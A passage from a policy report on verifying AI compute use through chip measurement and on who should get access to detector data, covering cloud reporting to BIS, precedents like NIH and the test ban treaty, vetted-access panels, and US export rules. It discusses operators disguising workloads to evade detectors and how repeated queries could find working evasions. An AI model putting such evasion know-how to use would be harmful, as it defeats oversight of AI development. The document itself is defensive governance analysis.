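Publishing totals by category, as Dean and Larsen propose, would meet much of the public's interest in knowing how much computing goes to different uses. Releasing individual records is riskier because they can identify customers even without names, as the TRACE researchers concluded.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a restricted channel. Twice a year, cloud companies would report each customer's total computing to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on commercial technology, or to accredited auditors. The total would be:

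Computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer used 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer used 40 per cent of that capacity:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1 per cent of the threshold in the rescinded US reporting rule. Billing and usage logs, and telemetry where the company has it, would support the figure. The auditor would still depend on the cloud company for most of these numbers, so random checks of the underlying records would be valuable even though the public would never see them.

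### Where the precedents fail

Most of the older regimes are based on the assumption that the holder can separate those it wants to help from those it fears, but in an agreement between governments, the same party may belong to both groups.

A government under inspection will probably insist on seeing the detector, whereas malware writers have no right to inspect antivirus products and card thieves have no seat on the group that keeps the attack catalogue. Chip makers do help run that catalogue, so a party under test can sometimes see the methods without ruining the test. But chip makers usually want their cards to resist attack, while an operator that hopes to train in secret would benefit from every weakness it learned about.

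Limits on inspection rights can protect equipment in use. Borrowing from nuclear safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that a data-centre owner could examine a random sample of the measuring devices for unauthorised functions. This works for identical sensors but not for a detector, because examining one copy of a detector reveals all the others.

Vetting is also less effective against an evader that owns the same chips. An applicant refused access to human genomes cannot easily collect thousands of its own, but a government with its own GPUs can record traces without applying for access. Restricting ordinary traces would then mainly inconvenience universities and small companies.

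Screening by nationality is particularly ill-suited to AI measurement data. NIH bars institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled data, and China would likely be a party to any major agreement on AI computing. Under a scheme copied from NIH, China would be asked to accept a detector that its scientists had been forbidden to test, yet Chinese operators could still measure their own chips.

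The nuclear test ban treaty comes closest to solving this problem because every country that has signed it receives the raw data, including the countries most able to hide a test. But an AI operator can change its programs every day, while a country cannot easily redesign an underground explosion or the rock around it. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for deciding who gets the measurements, but weak evidence that a detector would still work after everyone had studied it.

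Secrecy from the other party and secrecy from the public are therefore separate choices. Two governments could both hold a detector and agree not to publish it, which would keep it from cloud customers and from countries outside the agreement. A cloud company that keeps its detector from customers could still let a few independent researchers test it.

### What vetted access would require

Some data, such as disguises that still defeat every detector, may be too sensitive to publish but too useful to restrict to the operator and the verifier. A scheme for sharing such data with approved researchers would need several things that the older regimes often lacked.

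**A decision-maker both sides accept.** In an agreement between two governments, the decision-maker could be a panel with equal numbers from each side and a chair both have approved. The panel needs a rule for tied votes. Either side could block research that might embarrass it if a tie meant refusal, or get data for its own evaders if a tie meant approval. Letting the chair break ties avoids both problems but makes the choice of chair much more contentious.

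The panel's published criteria could include a specific research question, an institution that takes responsibility, named users and adequate security. The panel should also ask who employs the applicants and whether that employer operates chips under inspection. Those facts are more relevant than nationality, and the panel can check them more easily than it can judge someone's intentions.

**Logs and limits on questions.** The most sensitive data could stay in a secure facility that returns only results. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse private data without revealing them. They expect that governments could begin to verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The same facility could hold restricted measurements, but it would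 still need to limit queries. Suppose 5 per cent of an applicant's disguises would escape the detector, and that each has an independent chance. The probability of finding at least one that works in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 23 per cent with five attempts and 95 per cent with 60. Someone checking a log would see the 60 questions only afterwards. The facility could instead report one accuracy figure for a large batch of recordings, which is usually what an honest researcher needs. It could also forbid very small batches and batches that differ by a single recording.

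**Renewal and deletion.** Approval would last a year, as at NIH, so the panel could regularly review what each user had done. Users who left a project would lose access, and downloaded copies would need a deletion date. Nobody can fully enforce deletion, which is another reason to keep the most sensitive recordings in the facility.

**Appeal.** GISAID's suspensions show the risk of letting the body that writes the rules also judge disputes. Applicants should get written reasons for a decision by a fixed date and be able to appeal to people who did not make it.

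Each restriction could have a review date and expire then unless the panel renewed it with reasons. The arrival of a new generation of chips or a retrained detector would be a natural time for a review. Without an expiry date, recordings could stay restricted long after the risk had passed because nobody was responsible for releasing them.

Such a scheme also needs money after its first grant runs out, as the closure of IMPACT showed. Vetting should be affordable at first, because few people work on AI hardware verification. A measurement panel might see a few dozen requests a year, compared with the tens of thousands that NIH has to process.

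As of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a vetted-access scheme for AI hardware measurements. The nearest equivalent is perhaps Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program*, which gives access to a test site rather than a dataset. Qualified researchers can use the site, in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they publish a write-up. The site has one equipment cabinet, does not guarantee a GPU, and is unsuitable for measuring large AI jobs. MATS describes GPU test benches that outside collaborators can use with individual approval, but this is also access to equipment rather than data. Neither description mentions an appeals process or a date for reviewing the restrictions.

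### How US export rules treat restricted data

A US research group that restricts part of its dataset may also change the data's legal status, a problem US officials faced with the H5N1 papers. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, exclude material that is already public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An ordinary open download should meet that test, but a download open to anyone who registers probably would not if its terms forbid passing the data on.

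Unpublished work can be exempt too. The rule reproduced by Stony Brook University excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older guide, explains that the work qualifies even if no journal accepts it. In its account of published material, the guide makes an exception for encryption code.

Accepting restrictions can remove this protection. Under a BIS note to the rule, research results that fall within the regulations' general scope become subject to them once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary. LBNL, a US national laboratory in Berkeley, tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no limits on publication or access, such as a sponsor's right to approve publications or citizenship limits on who may join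 the team. Vetting by nationality could therefore create a legal problem for the researchers as well as a diplomatic one.

Whether material subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. Raw current traces may not count as controlled technology, but a trained detector is software and would need closer review. A licence requirement can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export".

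A group can reduce the difficulty by splitting its dataset early. Ordinary traces and analysis code that it publishes without conditions should stay outside the regulations, even if it withholds the disguise programs. It would need legal advice before promising anyone abroad access to the restricted part.
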